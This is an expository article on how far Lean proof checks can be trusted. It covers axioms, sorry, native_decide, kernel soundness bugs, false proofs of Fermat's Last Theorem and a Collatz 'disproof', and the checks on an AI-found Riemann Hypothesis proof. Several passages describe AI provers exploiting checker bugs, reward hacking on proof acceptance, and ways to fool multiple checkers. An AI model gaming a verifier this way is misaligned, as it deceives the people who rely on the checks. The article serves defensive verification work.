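Someone still has to read the statement and compare it with the original claim. One reader of Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) thought a Lean proof was more likely to fail because the statement was coded wrongly than because Lean had a bug. Another warned that people who can't read Lean don't know what they have formalized. Many experts will check the statement of a famous conjecture. Timothy Chow thought an ordinary lemma in a preprint was much harder to check, because an average referee would struggle to confirm that the Lean theorem matched the one in the paper, even with a cooperative author. Elliot Glazer thought the best current advice for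 such a referee was to consult a Lean expert.

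## What do added axioms let a proof assume?

Even if a theorem's statement matches what its author meant, its proof may rely on a false assumption. When a user declares `axiom h : P`, Lean's kernel checks only that `P` is a well-formed type, then accepts `h` as a proof of `P`.

Lean's *Axioms*, a chapter of the reference manual, shows the worst case in two lines:

```
axiom false_is_true : False
theorem two_eq_five : 2 = 5 := false_is_true.elim
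```

The first line postulates a proof of `False`. The second uses the rule that anything follows from `False`. Lean has this rule because `False` has no constructors, so a function that takes a proof of `False` has no cases to handle. Any other proposition could replace `2 = 5` in the second line. With this axiom, Lean can prove that there is a prime greater than 5 and also that there is none. Lean's acceptance of a proof is then no evidence that the statement is true, however carefully someone wrote the statement and whichever proof the prover chose.

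Few people would postulate `False` directly, but an axiom can look reasonable and still lead to it. Consider functions that take a list and return a list, and that work for elements of any type, such as reversing the list. Suppose `f` is such a function and `g` is a function on elements. It seems that applying `g` to every element and then `f` to the list should give the same result as applying `f` first. This principle does hold in some programming languages, but Lean's manual shows that postulating it in Lean leads to a contradiction:

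1. Using excluded middle, define an `f` that returns the empty list if the elements are natural numbers, and otherwise returns the list unchanged. Lean can't compile this function, but it accepts the definition.
2. Take a list with one element that is not a number, and let `g` send everything to 42.
3. Applying `g` first gives `[42]`, which is a list of numbers, so `f` returns `[]`.
4. Applying `f` first leaves the list unchanged, and `g` then gives `[42]`.
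5. The axiom makes the two results equal, so `[] = [42]`, which Lean can refute.

### Lean's three standard axioms

Nearly all classical mathematics in Lean relies on three axioms that come with the system: `propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice`.

Propositional extensionality, or `propext`, makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. Users can often do without it. For example, the ordinary rules for "and" are enough to replace `a` with an equivalent `b` in "`a` and `c`". But if `P` is an arbitrary property of propositions, getting from `P a` to `P b` requires an axiom, as the Lean Language Reference's *Propositions* explains. `propext` is commonly used to prove that sets are equal. Theorem Proving in Lean 4 defines a set of numbers as a function that maps each number to the proposition that the number is in the set. "n is an even prime" and "n = 2" are different propositions,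 but they are equivalent for every n. `propext` makes them equal for each n, and function extensionality, the principle that functions are equal if they have the same output for every input, then makes the two sets equal.

`Quot.sound` is about quotients, which treat related objects as the same. For example, a quotient can treat numbers as the same if they leave the same remainder when divided by 7. Lean has built-in operations that form a type of classes, put each number into its class and define functions on classes. These operations would still work if every number had its own class. `Quot.sound` adds that related numbers have equal classes, so the class of 3 equals the class of 10. To define a function on classes, a user must prove that it gives equal results for related numbers. Testing whether a number is divisible by 7 meets this condition, but returning the number itself does not.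 If Lean allowed the second function, applying it to the classes of 3 and 10 would give 3 = 10, much as `getWitness` would give 11 = 7.

Function extensionality follows from `Quot.sound`, so Lean doesn't need a separate axiom for it:

1. Call two functions related if they agree on every input, and form the quotient.
2. Related functions have the same value at any input x, so "the value at x" also makes sense for a class. Taking these values for every x turns a class back into a function.
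3. If `f` and `g` agree everywhere, `Quot.sound` makes their classes equal. Turning both classes back into functions gives `f = g`.

`Classical.choice` is the only one of the three that produces data, since the other two produce only proofs of equations. Together with the two extensionality principles, it also implies excluded middle, a result known as Diaconescu's theorem. The proof in Lean relies on proof irrelevance. For any proposition `p`:

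1. Let `U` be the set of propositions x such that x = `True` or `p` holds. Let `V` be the set of propositions x such that x = `False` or `p` holds. `True` is in `U` and `False` is in `V`, so neither set is empty.
2. Use choice to pick `u` from `U` and `v` from `V`. By the definitions of the sets, either `p` holds, or `u` is `True` and `v` is `False`. In the second case, `u` and `v` differ.
3. If `p` holds, both sets contain every proposition, so they are equal by extensionality. The proofs that they are nonempty then prove the same proposition, so those proofs are equal too. Choice therefore picks the same element from both sets, and `u = v`.
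4. So if `u` and `v` differ, `p` is false. With step 2, this gives "`p` or not `p`".

If choice could depend on which nonemptiness proof it received, step 3 would fail.

### How much Lean assumes

The consistency proof in Carneiro's 2019 thesis assumes ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory including choice, and n inaccessible cardinals for every number n. The thesis's abstract, reproduced in Broekhoff's *Don’t trust, verify* (2025), describes this assumption as optimal and relatively weak for its kind.

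It is optimal because Lean can build a model of ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals for any particular n. Suppose ZFC with five inaccessible cardinals could prove Lean consistent. Since Lean proves that this set theory is consistent, the set theory could then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do this. The same argument applies to any other fixed number of inaccessible cardinals.

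A consistent system can still prove false statements. Bresolin and Mamino, in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, give the example of ZFC with the added axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". If ZFC is consistent, so is this theory, yet it proves the false statement that ZFC is inconsistent. A mathematician who accepts only that Lean is consistent might therefore doubt a Lean proof of, say, the twin prime conjecture.

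Bresolin and Mamino remove this doubt for statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers by showing that Lean proves such a statement exactly when ZFC with inaccessible cardinals does. (They describe the set theory as having infinitely many of these cardinals, but their argument uses only finitely many for each theorem.) So a mathematician who accepts that set theory should accept a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture. The result covers much of everyday mathematics, but not statements about all functions from real numbers to real numbers. It relies on Carneiro's set-theoretic model, which does not directly cover some features of Lean 4.

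Even without the three axioms, excluded middle alone makes Lean's type theory very strong. Carneiro (2026), in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, uses only `Prop`, the next two universes and excluded middle to prove that ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, is consistent.

The difficult part is ZF's axiom of replacement, which says that if a rule assigns exactly one object to each element of a set, the assigned objects also form a set. To build that set in Lean, a user needs a function that returns the objects, but the restriction on getting data from proofs means that a proof that each object exists doesn't provide one. `Classical.choice` would provide the function, but Carneiro instead uses recursion on accessibility proofs, which the restriction allows. Either this recursion makes replacement hold for all the sets he constructs, or some smaller collection of them is already a model of ZF.

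Lean reports that Carneiro's theorem depends on no axioms, although the theorem assumes excluded middle. Carneiro wrote excluded middle as a hypothesis, so it appears in the theorem's statement and not in the list of axioms. A reader has to check both to find everything a theorem assumes.

### Sorry

Lean users often outline a long proof before filling in the details, writing `sorry` in place of each missing proof. Lean accepts the file but gives a warning. The placeholder `sorry` uses an axiom called `sorryAx`, which supplies an element of any type, including `False`. Lean can also insert this axiom when a proof ends in an error.

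Someone who looks only at a finished theorem may not notice a gap in a lemma it uses. If a lemma about primes contains `sorry` and a theorem in another file uses it, the theorem's own proof is still complete, so the editor puts blue check marks beside it. But `#print axioms` lists `sorryAx` for both the lemma and the theorem. The Lean Language Reference therefore advises readers to run the command and look for anything other than the three standard axioms. Any other name means the theorem depends on an additional assumption.

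Library authors can automate this check by recording the expected list in a file. If a later change introduces `sorryAx` or another unexpected axiom, Lean reports an error when someone builds the file.

`#print axioms` inspects the stored terms from outside the logic, so it can list different axioms for two definitionally equal proofs, for example if only one of them uses choice.

### Proofs that rely on compiled code

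Some proofs require more calculation than the kernel can do in reasonable time. For these, the tactic `native_decide` compiles a decision procedure to machine code and runs it. This can be much faster than `decide`, which evaluates the procedure step by step. But the kernel does not check the calculation, so the user has to trust the compiled program's answer.

Lean 4.29.0 changed how these proofs work. In earlier versions, the kernel got the answer from the compiler, and the axiom list included a general entry, `Lean.trustCompiler`. Breitner's *Heads up* (2026) announced the new design, in which the tactic runs the program and, if the answer is "true", adds an axiom stating that result. Each calculation gets its own axiom, and a user can click on the axiom's name to find the tactic that added it.

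Users who allow such axioms have to trust not only the kernel but also the compiler and every instruction that tells it to replace a function's definition with faster code. Lean's libraries contain many of these replacements, and anyone can add more. If the faster code gives a different answer from the definition, `native_decide` may prove something false. In *ofReduceBool and all that* (2025), Carneiro complains that users are trusting "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler". He thinks the axiom entry is useful mainly for confirming that a proof does not rely on compiled code.

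Lean's developers are less worried about tactics that use compiled code for one specific purpose. For example, `bv_decide` proves statements about binary numbers of a fixed length. It can send the problem to an outside solver, which returns a certificate that compiled Lean code then checks. Users have to trust this compiled code, but not the solver. The manual calls such tactics generally trustworthy, since the code they rely on is fixed and Lean's developers have vetted it. Independent checkers still cannot repeat the calculation, because they have no access to Lean's compiler.

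The axiom list has not always shown when a proof depends on compiled code. Carneiro (2023) showed in *soundness bug* that compiled evaluation could lead to a proof of `False` for which `#print axioms` reported no axioms. He proposed making the dependence an axiom so that it would appear in the list.

### A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that for n > 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Andrew Wiles's proof is long and difficult, and Anthropic's Lean version has 13 million lines. In September 2026, the software security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. The post shows a "proof" that fits in a screenshot, with Lean 4.33.1's blue check marks beside it.

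The proof exploits a fault in `String.Pos.Raw.extract`, a low-level function that cuts a piece out of a text string. For some extreme inputs, the function's compiled code returned a different string from its logical definition. Ordinary evaluation therefore proved one answer and `native_decide` proved a contradictory one, so Lean could derive `False`, and then Fermat's Last Theorem. Trail of Bits found the fault while testing a new code-review method with the AI model GPT-5.6.

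The fault affects all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for a related memory-safety problem about three hours after the report. They fixed the disagreement between the definition and the compiled code five days after the report, and version 4.34.0-rc1 includes that fix.

Trail of Bits says that this is not a kernel soundness issue. Under the new design of `native_decide`, the kernel received the false answer as an axiom, and everything it derived from that axiom followed correctly. The axiom list shows the problem:

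`[propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound, flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1]`

The fourth entry is not one of Lean's standard axioms, so a reader who followed the manual's advice would have noticed it. Comparator would also reject the proof if the requester permitted only the three standard axioms. But a correct proof that uses `native_decide` has the same kind of entry in its axiom list. A reader who routinely allowed such entries would need to examine the calculation to discover that this one was wrong.

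## How have proof checkers come to accept false proofs?

The choice of proof matters when the checker has a soundness bug, a mistake that lets it accept a proof of a false statement. Such a checker accepts some terms that prove nothing, and a prover that searches for anything the checker will accept may find one of them. The user sees "accepted" whether or not the term is a valid proof.

A soundness bug usually leads to a proof of `False`, so a prover that has found such a bug can get the checker to accept the Riemann Hypothesis in one file and its negation in another. The prover can then choose which statements the checker accepts, as well as whether to supply a proof.

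Mathematicians can use a buggy kernel for years without noticing the bug. Suppose one declaration in a billion triggers a bug by accident. A library of 283,000 theorems then has about a 0.03 percent chance of containing such a declaration. Someone searching for a false proof can trigger the bug on purpose by reading the kernel's published source code, finding a missing check, and building a declaration that the check would have rejected.

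A prover can also exploit a bug without malice. If training rewards a language model whenever the checker accepts a proof, exploiting a bug earns the same reward as proving the theorem. Hacker News commenters discussing one of the bugs below recalled a program that was trained not to lose at Tetris and learned to pause the game.

### A missing check for free variables

In July 2026, two people working with AI models found soundness bugs in Lean's official kernel. Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, found issue #14484, which involved free variables. A variable is free if nothing in the expression introduces it, like the `x` in `x + 1` but not the `x` in `fun x => x + 1`. A finished declaration should contain no free variables, since nothing determines what they stand for. The kernel enforced this rule for definitions and theorems but not for a third kind of declaration, used for constants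 whose value Lean keeps hidden. On July 22, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced a fix that extends the rule to these declarations. Unlike the next bug, this one didn't affect checks with Comparator.

### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by 3 and adds 1. Repeating this from 6 gives 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture, open for nearly a century, is that every starting number eventually reaches 1.

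On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no `sorry`. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of the independent checker nanoda.

The theorem depended on a bug in how the kernel handled nested inductive types, as Leonardo de Moura explains in a postmortem that skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The definition of a nested inductive type places the new type inside another one. In a family tree, for example, each person has a list of children, and each child is the root of a smaller family tree, so the definition of "tree" mentions "list of trees".

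The kernel translates a nested definition into a simpler one by replacing the general list type with an auxiliary type. If the outer type has a parameter that none of its constructors mention, the translation drops that parameter. The kernel did not separately check the argument the original definition gave for it, so it could accept an ill-typed expression, which could lead to a proof of `False`.

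De Moura calls this an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's theory, since the rules require every argument to have the right type. The elaborator would have caught the bad argument in an ordinary source file, so triggering the bug required a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. Lean's users aren't supposed to have to trust the elaborator, but in this case only the elaborator checked the argument's type.

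Comparator by itself did not protect against the bug, because the bad definition survived the export to a plain data file and Comparator then sent it to the same kernel. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that an attacker could exploit the bug even when Comparator was used.

nanoda is a separate implementation, written in Rust by Chris Bailey, and it did check the argument that the official kernel skipped. But older versions of nanoda had an unrelated bug. When an expression read a field out of a structure, they didn't verify the name it gave for the structure's type. Kumar's proof placed an expression that old versions of nanoda would wrongly accept in the one spot where the official kernel didn't look. Each checker made a different mistake, and a single proof used both.

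Jeremy Chen reported the nanoda bug, and it was already fixed a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that both bugs surfaced around the same time because models strong enough to find them had become available.

On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's repository to a small proof of `False` and opened issue #14576. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later, Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements, and a new release came out the same day. For the three days before that, a user who ran only the official kernel would have seen it accept a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

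### Twelve changes to the kernel

The developers also looked for related mistakes. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), published on August 10, lists twelve changes to the kernel, including the fixes for Hulin's and Kumar's bugs. It calls five of them fixes for soundness bugs or issues, and a sixth a fix for a possible one:

| What could go wrong | Classification | Could it affect a check with Comparator? |
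|---|---|---|
| The kernel did not type-check some arguments in nested inductive types (#14576) | Soundness bug | Yes |
| The kernel did not recognize that some universe expressions may come out as `Prop` | Soundness bug | Yes |
| The kernel allowed free variables in hidden values (#14484) | Soundness bug | No |
| A user's names could clash with names the kernel makes up for nested types | Soundness bug | No |
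| A fault in the module system | Soundness issue | No |
| Other checks against free variables were incomplete | Possible soundness issue | No |

Of the other six, one affects only definitions marked as partial or unsafe, and the developers know of no way to use it to break soundness. Another is explicitly not a soundness bug. The remaining four harden the kernel by checking more of its assumptions explicitly or checking them sooner.

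Several of these mistakes involve a check that the kernel made in some places but not in others. Three of the twelve changes concern nested inductive types, whose definitions the kernel must translate before checking. The bug with `Prop` matters because Lean restricts getting data from proofs, and the kernel can enforce that restriction only if it correctly identifies which types are propositions. The irrelevance bug described earlier had a similar cause, but it was fixed in a later change that is not on the August list.

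According to the release notes, bugs in the "yes" rows affect Comparator unless the user also runs an external checker such as nanoda. Kumar's proof had passed both, so the protection depends on how likely two checkers are to accept the same false proof.

### The arithmetic of two checkers

For two checkers A and B,

`P(both accept) = P(A accepts) × P(B accepts, given that A accepts)`

where the probabilities are for a false proof. Suppose each checker wrongly accepts one false proof in 1,000. If the failures are independent, then knowing that A failed tells us nothing about B, so the second factor is also 1/1,000. Both checkers then accept only one false proof in a million.

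Now suppose the two checkers share some mistakes, so that B accepts a tenth of the false proofs that get past A. One false proof in 10,000 now gets past both, a hundred times as many as before. If B is a copy of A in another programming language, it may accept nearly every false proof that A accepts, and running it adds almost nothing. Lean4Lean is partly in this position. Lean Kernel Arena describes it as derived directly from the official C++ kernel, likely to share some of its bugs, and "not really an independent implementation". It did share bug #14576, because its code for inductive types is a port of the official code.

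All of this assumes that false proofs arise at random. A prover with information about both checkers can search for a single false proof that both accept. Its success then depends on whether each checker has a bug that it can find and combine with the other's, not on how rarely those bugs turn up by accident. If each checker has an even chance of containing such a bug, and every pair of bugs can be combined, the prover succeeds one time in four rather than one time in a million.

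An attacker can't always combine a bug in one checker with a bug in another. Putting two separate exploits in one file doesn't work, because every declaration has to pass both checkers and each would reject the exploit meant for the other. The Collatz proof passed both because the official kernel skipped an expression entirely, so the prover could fill it with whatever would exploit a bug in nanoda. A bug that requires a very specific expression in the same place leaves less room for a second exploit.

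So a second checker makes an attack harder, though by much less than multiplying the failure rates suggests. In the passage that skybrian quotes, de Moura also concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs in two implementations. He adds that users who rely on this need current versions of both. The latest version of nanoda on July 25 would have rejected Kumar's proof.

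If each of ten checkers had a 50% chance of containing a usable bug, the prover's chance of fooling all ten would be about 1 in 1,000, again generously assuming that the bugs are independent and can always be combined. The Lean FRO has promised to invest in more implementations, testing and hardening. A public place to compare the checkers' results already exists.

### The Lean Kernel Arena

Some of the Arena's test files contain valid proofs, others contain invalid ones, and some cover corner cases where either answer is acceptable. A checker can also decline a file that uses features it doesn't support. Accepting an invalid proof is the first thing that counts against a checker in the ranking.

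Breitner (2026) reported in *Lean Kernel Arena* that the site had five checkers in February 2026, including his own deliberately naive kernel. He promised a drink to anyone who found a flaw in that kernel. Writing the tests had already exposed faults in nanoda and Lean4Lean.

By late November, Lean Kernel Arena listed 36 proof checkers and 97 invalid proofs. The checkers include programs written in Rust, Haskell, COBOL, Fortran, x86 assembly and the typesetting language TeX. Fifteen checkers, including the official kernel, nanoda and Lean4Lean, rejected all 97 invalid proofs. Another twelve accepted none but declined some; the site counts crashes and timeouts as declining. The other nine accepted at least one.

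A second check can be quick. The official kernel takes about 34 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, and the fastest entry, nano-lean, takes about one minute.

The 36 entries are not all independent checkers. Some are two versions of one program, such as the official release and its nightly build, and others may have borrowed code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes kiota as written from scratch and "Not a nanoda fork", which its score alone wouldn't show.

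Even programs with different authors can fail together. One invalid file, whose name connects it with proof irrelevance and nested types, gets past six of the nine entries that still accept something. They include nanoclo, vow-lean-kernel, lazylean and metalean-slow, which wrongly accept 2, 2, 3 and 4 of the 97 invalid files. If these four failed independently at those rates, the chance that any one file would fool all of them would be

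`97 × (2/97) × (2/97) × (3/97) × (4/97) ≈ 1/19,000`

Picking out these four after seeing the results makes the coincidence look more striking than it is, and the Arena's tests are not a random sample. Still, the most likely explanation is that some points in Lean's rules are easy to get wrong, so separately written checkers tend to have bugs in the same places.

Checkers can also share mistakes because Lean has no complete specification. Breitner noted that someone writing a new checker has little guidance on Lean's rules except the official kernel, and he asked whether a new checker should copy all of that kernel's behaviour, including its odd corner cases. James E Hanson pointed out that nanoda accepted declarations labelled as theorems whose types were not propositions. This can't be used to prove `False`, but the official kernel forbids it, so Breitner thought other checkers should too,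 and Bailey added the check. Copying the kernel did no harm in this case, but if the kernel lacks a necessary check, an author who treats it as the standard may leave the check out as well.

The tests also cover mainly the mistakes that someone has thought of. Breitner reported in February that the official kernel, Lean4Lean and nanoda had each passed every test then on the site, though not all at the same time. By August, each of the three had needed at least one soundness fix. Once a bug is known, a new test can stop other checkers from repeating it, but a perfect score is weak evidence that a checker has no undiscovered bugs.

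The tests also don't cover how a checker reaches its users. Jason Rute suggested extending the site to whole attacks, including ones that change files on the computer. Breitner preferred to keep it a "nice safe walled garden" in which a checker only has to judge a text file. One of the Hacker News commenters worried that if users install the newest nanoda every day, a model could try to get a false theorem accepted by tampering with the downloads. The commenter expected such attempts to be much more common than soundness bugs. Frequent updates protect users from old bugs but give an attacker more chances to send them a corrupted version.

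### Checkers with proofs of their own

The Lean4Lean project aims to prove that a checker follows Lean's rules, instead of comparing checkers with each other. Carneiro also wants to use the project to justify future changes to the kernel before they can introduce a bug. As a program, Lean4Lean is already practical. Carneiro reports that it can check all of Mathlib and runs 20 to 50 percent slower than the official kernel.

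Lean4Lean's correctness proof is unfinished. Bug #14576 was in the code for nested inductive types, which falls in the largest gap in Carneiro's specification. Lean4Lean had this bug even though Carneiro had verified other parts of the program, and the proofs about those parts remained correct. A finished proof should have exposed the missing check, because code that ignores some of the arguments can't be proved to reject every ill-typed definition.

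Proving that a checker accepts only valid proofs doesn't ensure that it accepts all of them. On the Arena, Lean4Lean rejects every invalid file but also 7 of the 150 valid ones, including OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. For someone worried about false theorems, rejecting valid proofs is better than accepting invalid ones, but they can't use Lean4Lean to double-check the Navier–Stokes proof.

A proof that a checker is correct has to be checked too. If Lean's own kernel checks it, a soundness bug in that kernel could let a faulty proof through. This is unlikely if the author is honest, because people seldom hit such bugs by accident. If an untrusted AI wrote the correctness proof, it would deserve the same suspicion as the AI's other proofs. The proof is also about the checker's source code, but the user runs a compiled program. Trail of Bits published a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that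 depended on compiled code that did not match its definition.

### Why is it all in the kernel?

Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, drew a different lesson from the Collatz proof. He thinks Lean's kernel does too much. His Machine Logic post *Why is it all in the kernel?* opens with a mock announcement that someone has refuted the conjecture and that two checkers have accepted the proof. He adds that he isn't gloating, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and "a new and monstrous bug" might turn up there tomorrow.

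*What is the kernel?*, a chapter of the guide to writing Lean checkers, describes the kernel as the minimum machinery needed to build and check expressions in Lean's language. That minimum is still large, since it includes universes, inductive types, type inference, calculation and the test for definitional equality. According to one Hacker News commenter, the kernel of HOL Light is a single file of about 500 lines and has almost no built-in calculation beyond applying a function to its argument.

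HOL systems handle recursion and inductive types outside the kernel. When a user defines a recursive function in Isabelle, an untrusted program constructs the function from simpler notions and proves its equations by calling the kernel's basic rules. If that program misses a case, the construction fails or produces a less useful theorem, but it can't produce a false one. Lean's kernel handles recursion and inductive types itself, including the translation of nested types that was faulty in #14576. A HOL system does that sort of work outside its kernel, where the same oversight wouldn't have led to a proof of `False`.

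Paulson attributes the difference to proof objects, the terms that Lean keeps as proofs. Hacker News commenters quote him as saying that only systems with proof objects "seemingly need to put everything into the kernel". HOL Light can discard a proof once it has established the theorem. A system that keeps its proofs has to stop them from growing too large, which it can do by leaving calculations out of the proof and having the kernel repeat them.

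This is a good but not decisive reason for Lean's design. HOL Light has to justify each step of a calculation with a rule of inference, so a recorded proof would contain every step, while a Lean proof may need only `rfl`. Lean's kernel also has to calculate to compare types that contain numbers.

The logician Andrej Bauer had defended this kind of kernel a decade earlier. In a post on his blog, Mathematics and Computation (2016), he argued that logicians of the last century studied what people can prove in principle, but that computers make it important to ask how to prove things in practice. He wanted checkers flexible enough to directly express what mathematicians do, including calculation, and insisted that they still be trustworthy.

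Paulson's critics also point out that a small kernel still needs someone to examine it. In a forum thread that RebelPotato started, a commenter described finding soundness bugs in two or so major checkers for Metamath, a system so simple that checking a proof mostly means moving symbols around. The commenter attributed the bugs to how few people read the code. This is one person's account, but *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a set of lecture notes from Peano Lab, similarly warns that neither Lean's design nor the HOL design is automatically sound. A HOL kernel also relies on its programming language to stop other code from creating theorems, so a flaw in that language's type system could undermine the kernel.

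De Moura and Paulson guard against the same risk differently. Paulson would reduce the amount of trusted code, so that a prover has fewer places to find a bug. De Moura would have several kernels check the same proof, so that a prover has to find several bugs that work together. Lean's approach needs proof objects, because a second checker must have something to check. Peano Lab gives this as a reason for using proof objects in its teaching system, since users can store a proof, replay it later, or deliberately damage it to see whether the checker rejects it.

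The two defences can be combined. Some HOL systems can record their proofs for another program to recheck, though this takes extra time and storage. Another Hacker News commenter, who is developing a proof assistant called Practal, proposes starting from a kernel with a simple meaning and adding faster methods only after proving them correct. Such a system could calculate quickly without users having to trust the code that does this. Lean's developers would have to reorganize its kernel to work this way, and for now they are repairing and hardening the existing one.

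## What was checked when a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was accepted?

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. He published a four-page note and a Lean library, but no paper setting out the argument. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a browsable map of the library, lists 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, although nobody had read it.

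Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs and encodes how the primes are distributed. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on (the trivial zeros), and Riemann conjectured that every other zero has real part 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes up to x stays about as close to its predicted value as possible.

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. Sceptics had a second reason for distrust because Anthropic had gone public on the Nasdaq that week, according to *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (IBTimes Australia, 2026).

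### Whose statement did Alpöge prove?

The main theorem in Alpöge's library has the type `RiemannHypothesis`, Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis. Under that definition, every complex zero s of the zeta function has real part 1/2, unless s is a trivial zero or 1. The trivial zeros are given as −2(n + 1) for natural numbers n, which produces −2, −4, −6 and so on. The definition excludes 1 because the zeta function has no ordinary value there, but Lean has to assign it one, as it does for 1/0.

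The proposition would be trivially true if `riemannZeta`, Mathlib's name for the zeta function, were a function with no zeros. A prover who wrote the definition could have arranged that, but Alpöge and Claude didn't write it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that developed the theory of the zeta function in Mathlib and stated the hypothesis there more than a year before the proof. The project also proved Dirichlet's theorem, which implies that sequences like 3, 7, 11, 15, … contain infinitely many primes. Its members would probably have got stuck on that theorem if Mathlib had defined the wrong functions.

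Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, later tested the definition another way. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, he used the proof to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. Some such statements involve only whole numbers and familiar functions, so a reader can understand them without trusting anyone's definition of the zeta function.

The library has four more headline theorems. They include the same claim about zeros for all Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that mathematicians use to study primes in sequences like the one above. Press reports call this the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, though the name can also cover wider families of functions. Mathlib had no ready-made definitions for these four statements to match, so to know what the theorems mean, a reader has to examine `Statements.lean`, the file in Alpöge's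 own library that contains the statements.

### From the source files to the export

Sutherland published a log of his checks on the day of the release. Sutherland (2026), in *RH Lean proof*, gives these finishing times:

| November 20 (UTC) | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16:43 | Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| About 18:17 | Run every compiled file through Lean's kernel again | No rejections |
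| 19:05 | Run nanoda on the exported proof | Accepted |
| 21:19 | Run con-leche, a new checker, on the exported proof | Accepted |
| 21:19 | Compare the five theorems with separately exported statements | All five matched |
| About 21:55 | Run Lean4Lean on every compiled file | Accepted |

Compiling the library would not show that the proof is complete if the copy of Mathlib it depends on had been altered, for example to contain a different zeta function. Sutherland compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files, and 378 from other libraries that Mathlib needs, with the official copies and found them identical byte for byte.

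He then listed the axioms that the five theorems depend on and found only `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. This rules out the `native_decide` exploit behind the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. That exploit works in Lean 4.33.1, the version the library uses. Some of Alpöge's files contain heavy calculations, but the kernel carries them out itself.

The exported proof is a 61.6-gigabyte data file. To check what it proves, Sutherland used a much smaller export that contains the five statements, with `sorry` in place of each proof, and imports only Mathlib. A separate public project had produced an identical file. con-leche, which has its own version of Comparator's matching procedure, confirmed that the larger export proves all five statements.

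con-leche was barely finished when the proof appeared. Its author, Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that he began working towards it in July, when people were finding bugs in Lean's kernel. He had never seen an AI agent exploit such a bug unprompted, but he thought the real remedy was a checker with a proof of its own correctness, which Lean4Lean did not yet have.

Breitner first modified nanoda to justify every step in set theory, so whenever it found two expressions equal, it also had to prove that they stand for the same set. He abandoned this approach because the extra proofs made the program too slow. con-leche instead comes with a single formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false proof. It checked the export's 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads, while nanoda took almost 28 minutes on 80.

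Lean4Lean reached its default step limit on five files, but accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. The older copy of con-leche that comes with Lean 4.36.0 declined the proof, as did a related checker, con-ron, because both lacked support for one of its inductive types. The newer con-leche supported that type.

Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so his log alone shouldn't satisfy anyone who suspects that Claude produced a deceptive proof. But he also published the export, digital fingerprints of the files, and the commands for checking them. Running those commands requires a machine with about 100 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of other people compiled the library and got the same export.

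### The certificate of November 21

The certificate appeared less than a day after Sutherland's first results. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the statement. It certifies the Riemann Hypothesis and doesn't mention the other four theorems.

The communities checked that the formal statement is correct, the library compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. None of these checks requires anyone to understand the argument. They took the criteria from a Xena Project blog post dated November 12, eight days before Alpöge's release, so nobody had tailored them to his proof.

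Two of Sutherland's runs were unfinished when he updated his log on the evening of November 20. In one, Lean's official kernel was checking the export. The other was a complete run of Comparator, which had passed its statement comparison and axiom check but was waiting for the kernels. The latest report, in *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), is that both were still running when he updated the log on November 22.

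The joint statement of November 21 nevertheless lists the official kernel and con-ron among the programs that had checked the export. Both accounts can be true, because many people were running checks and someone else's could have finished first. The official kernel had also accepted every file twice on Sutherland's machine, once during compilation and once in the replay. Running it on the export guards against a program in the source files that interferes with those earlier checks. The export check is slow because the official kernel uses only one thread. nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 threads, which would be up to 37 hours on one.

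Understanding AI concluded that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. More precisely, a single proof would have to trigger a bug in each of them, as Kumar's Collatz proof did with two. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes it as reassuring that programmers have written kernels in several languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. This is less reassuring given the Lean Kernel Arena's results, in which different checkers made the same mistakes. con-leche's acceptance is stronger evidence than another unverified checker's would be, since a false proof would also need a flaw in con-leche's correctness proof or in how the program was compiled and run.

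### From 17 million lines to 76,000

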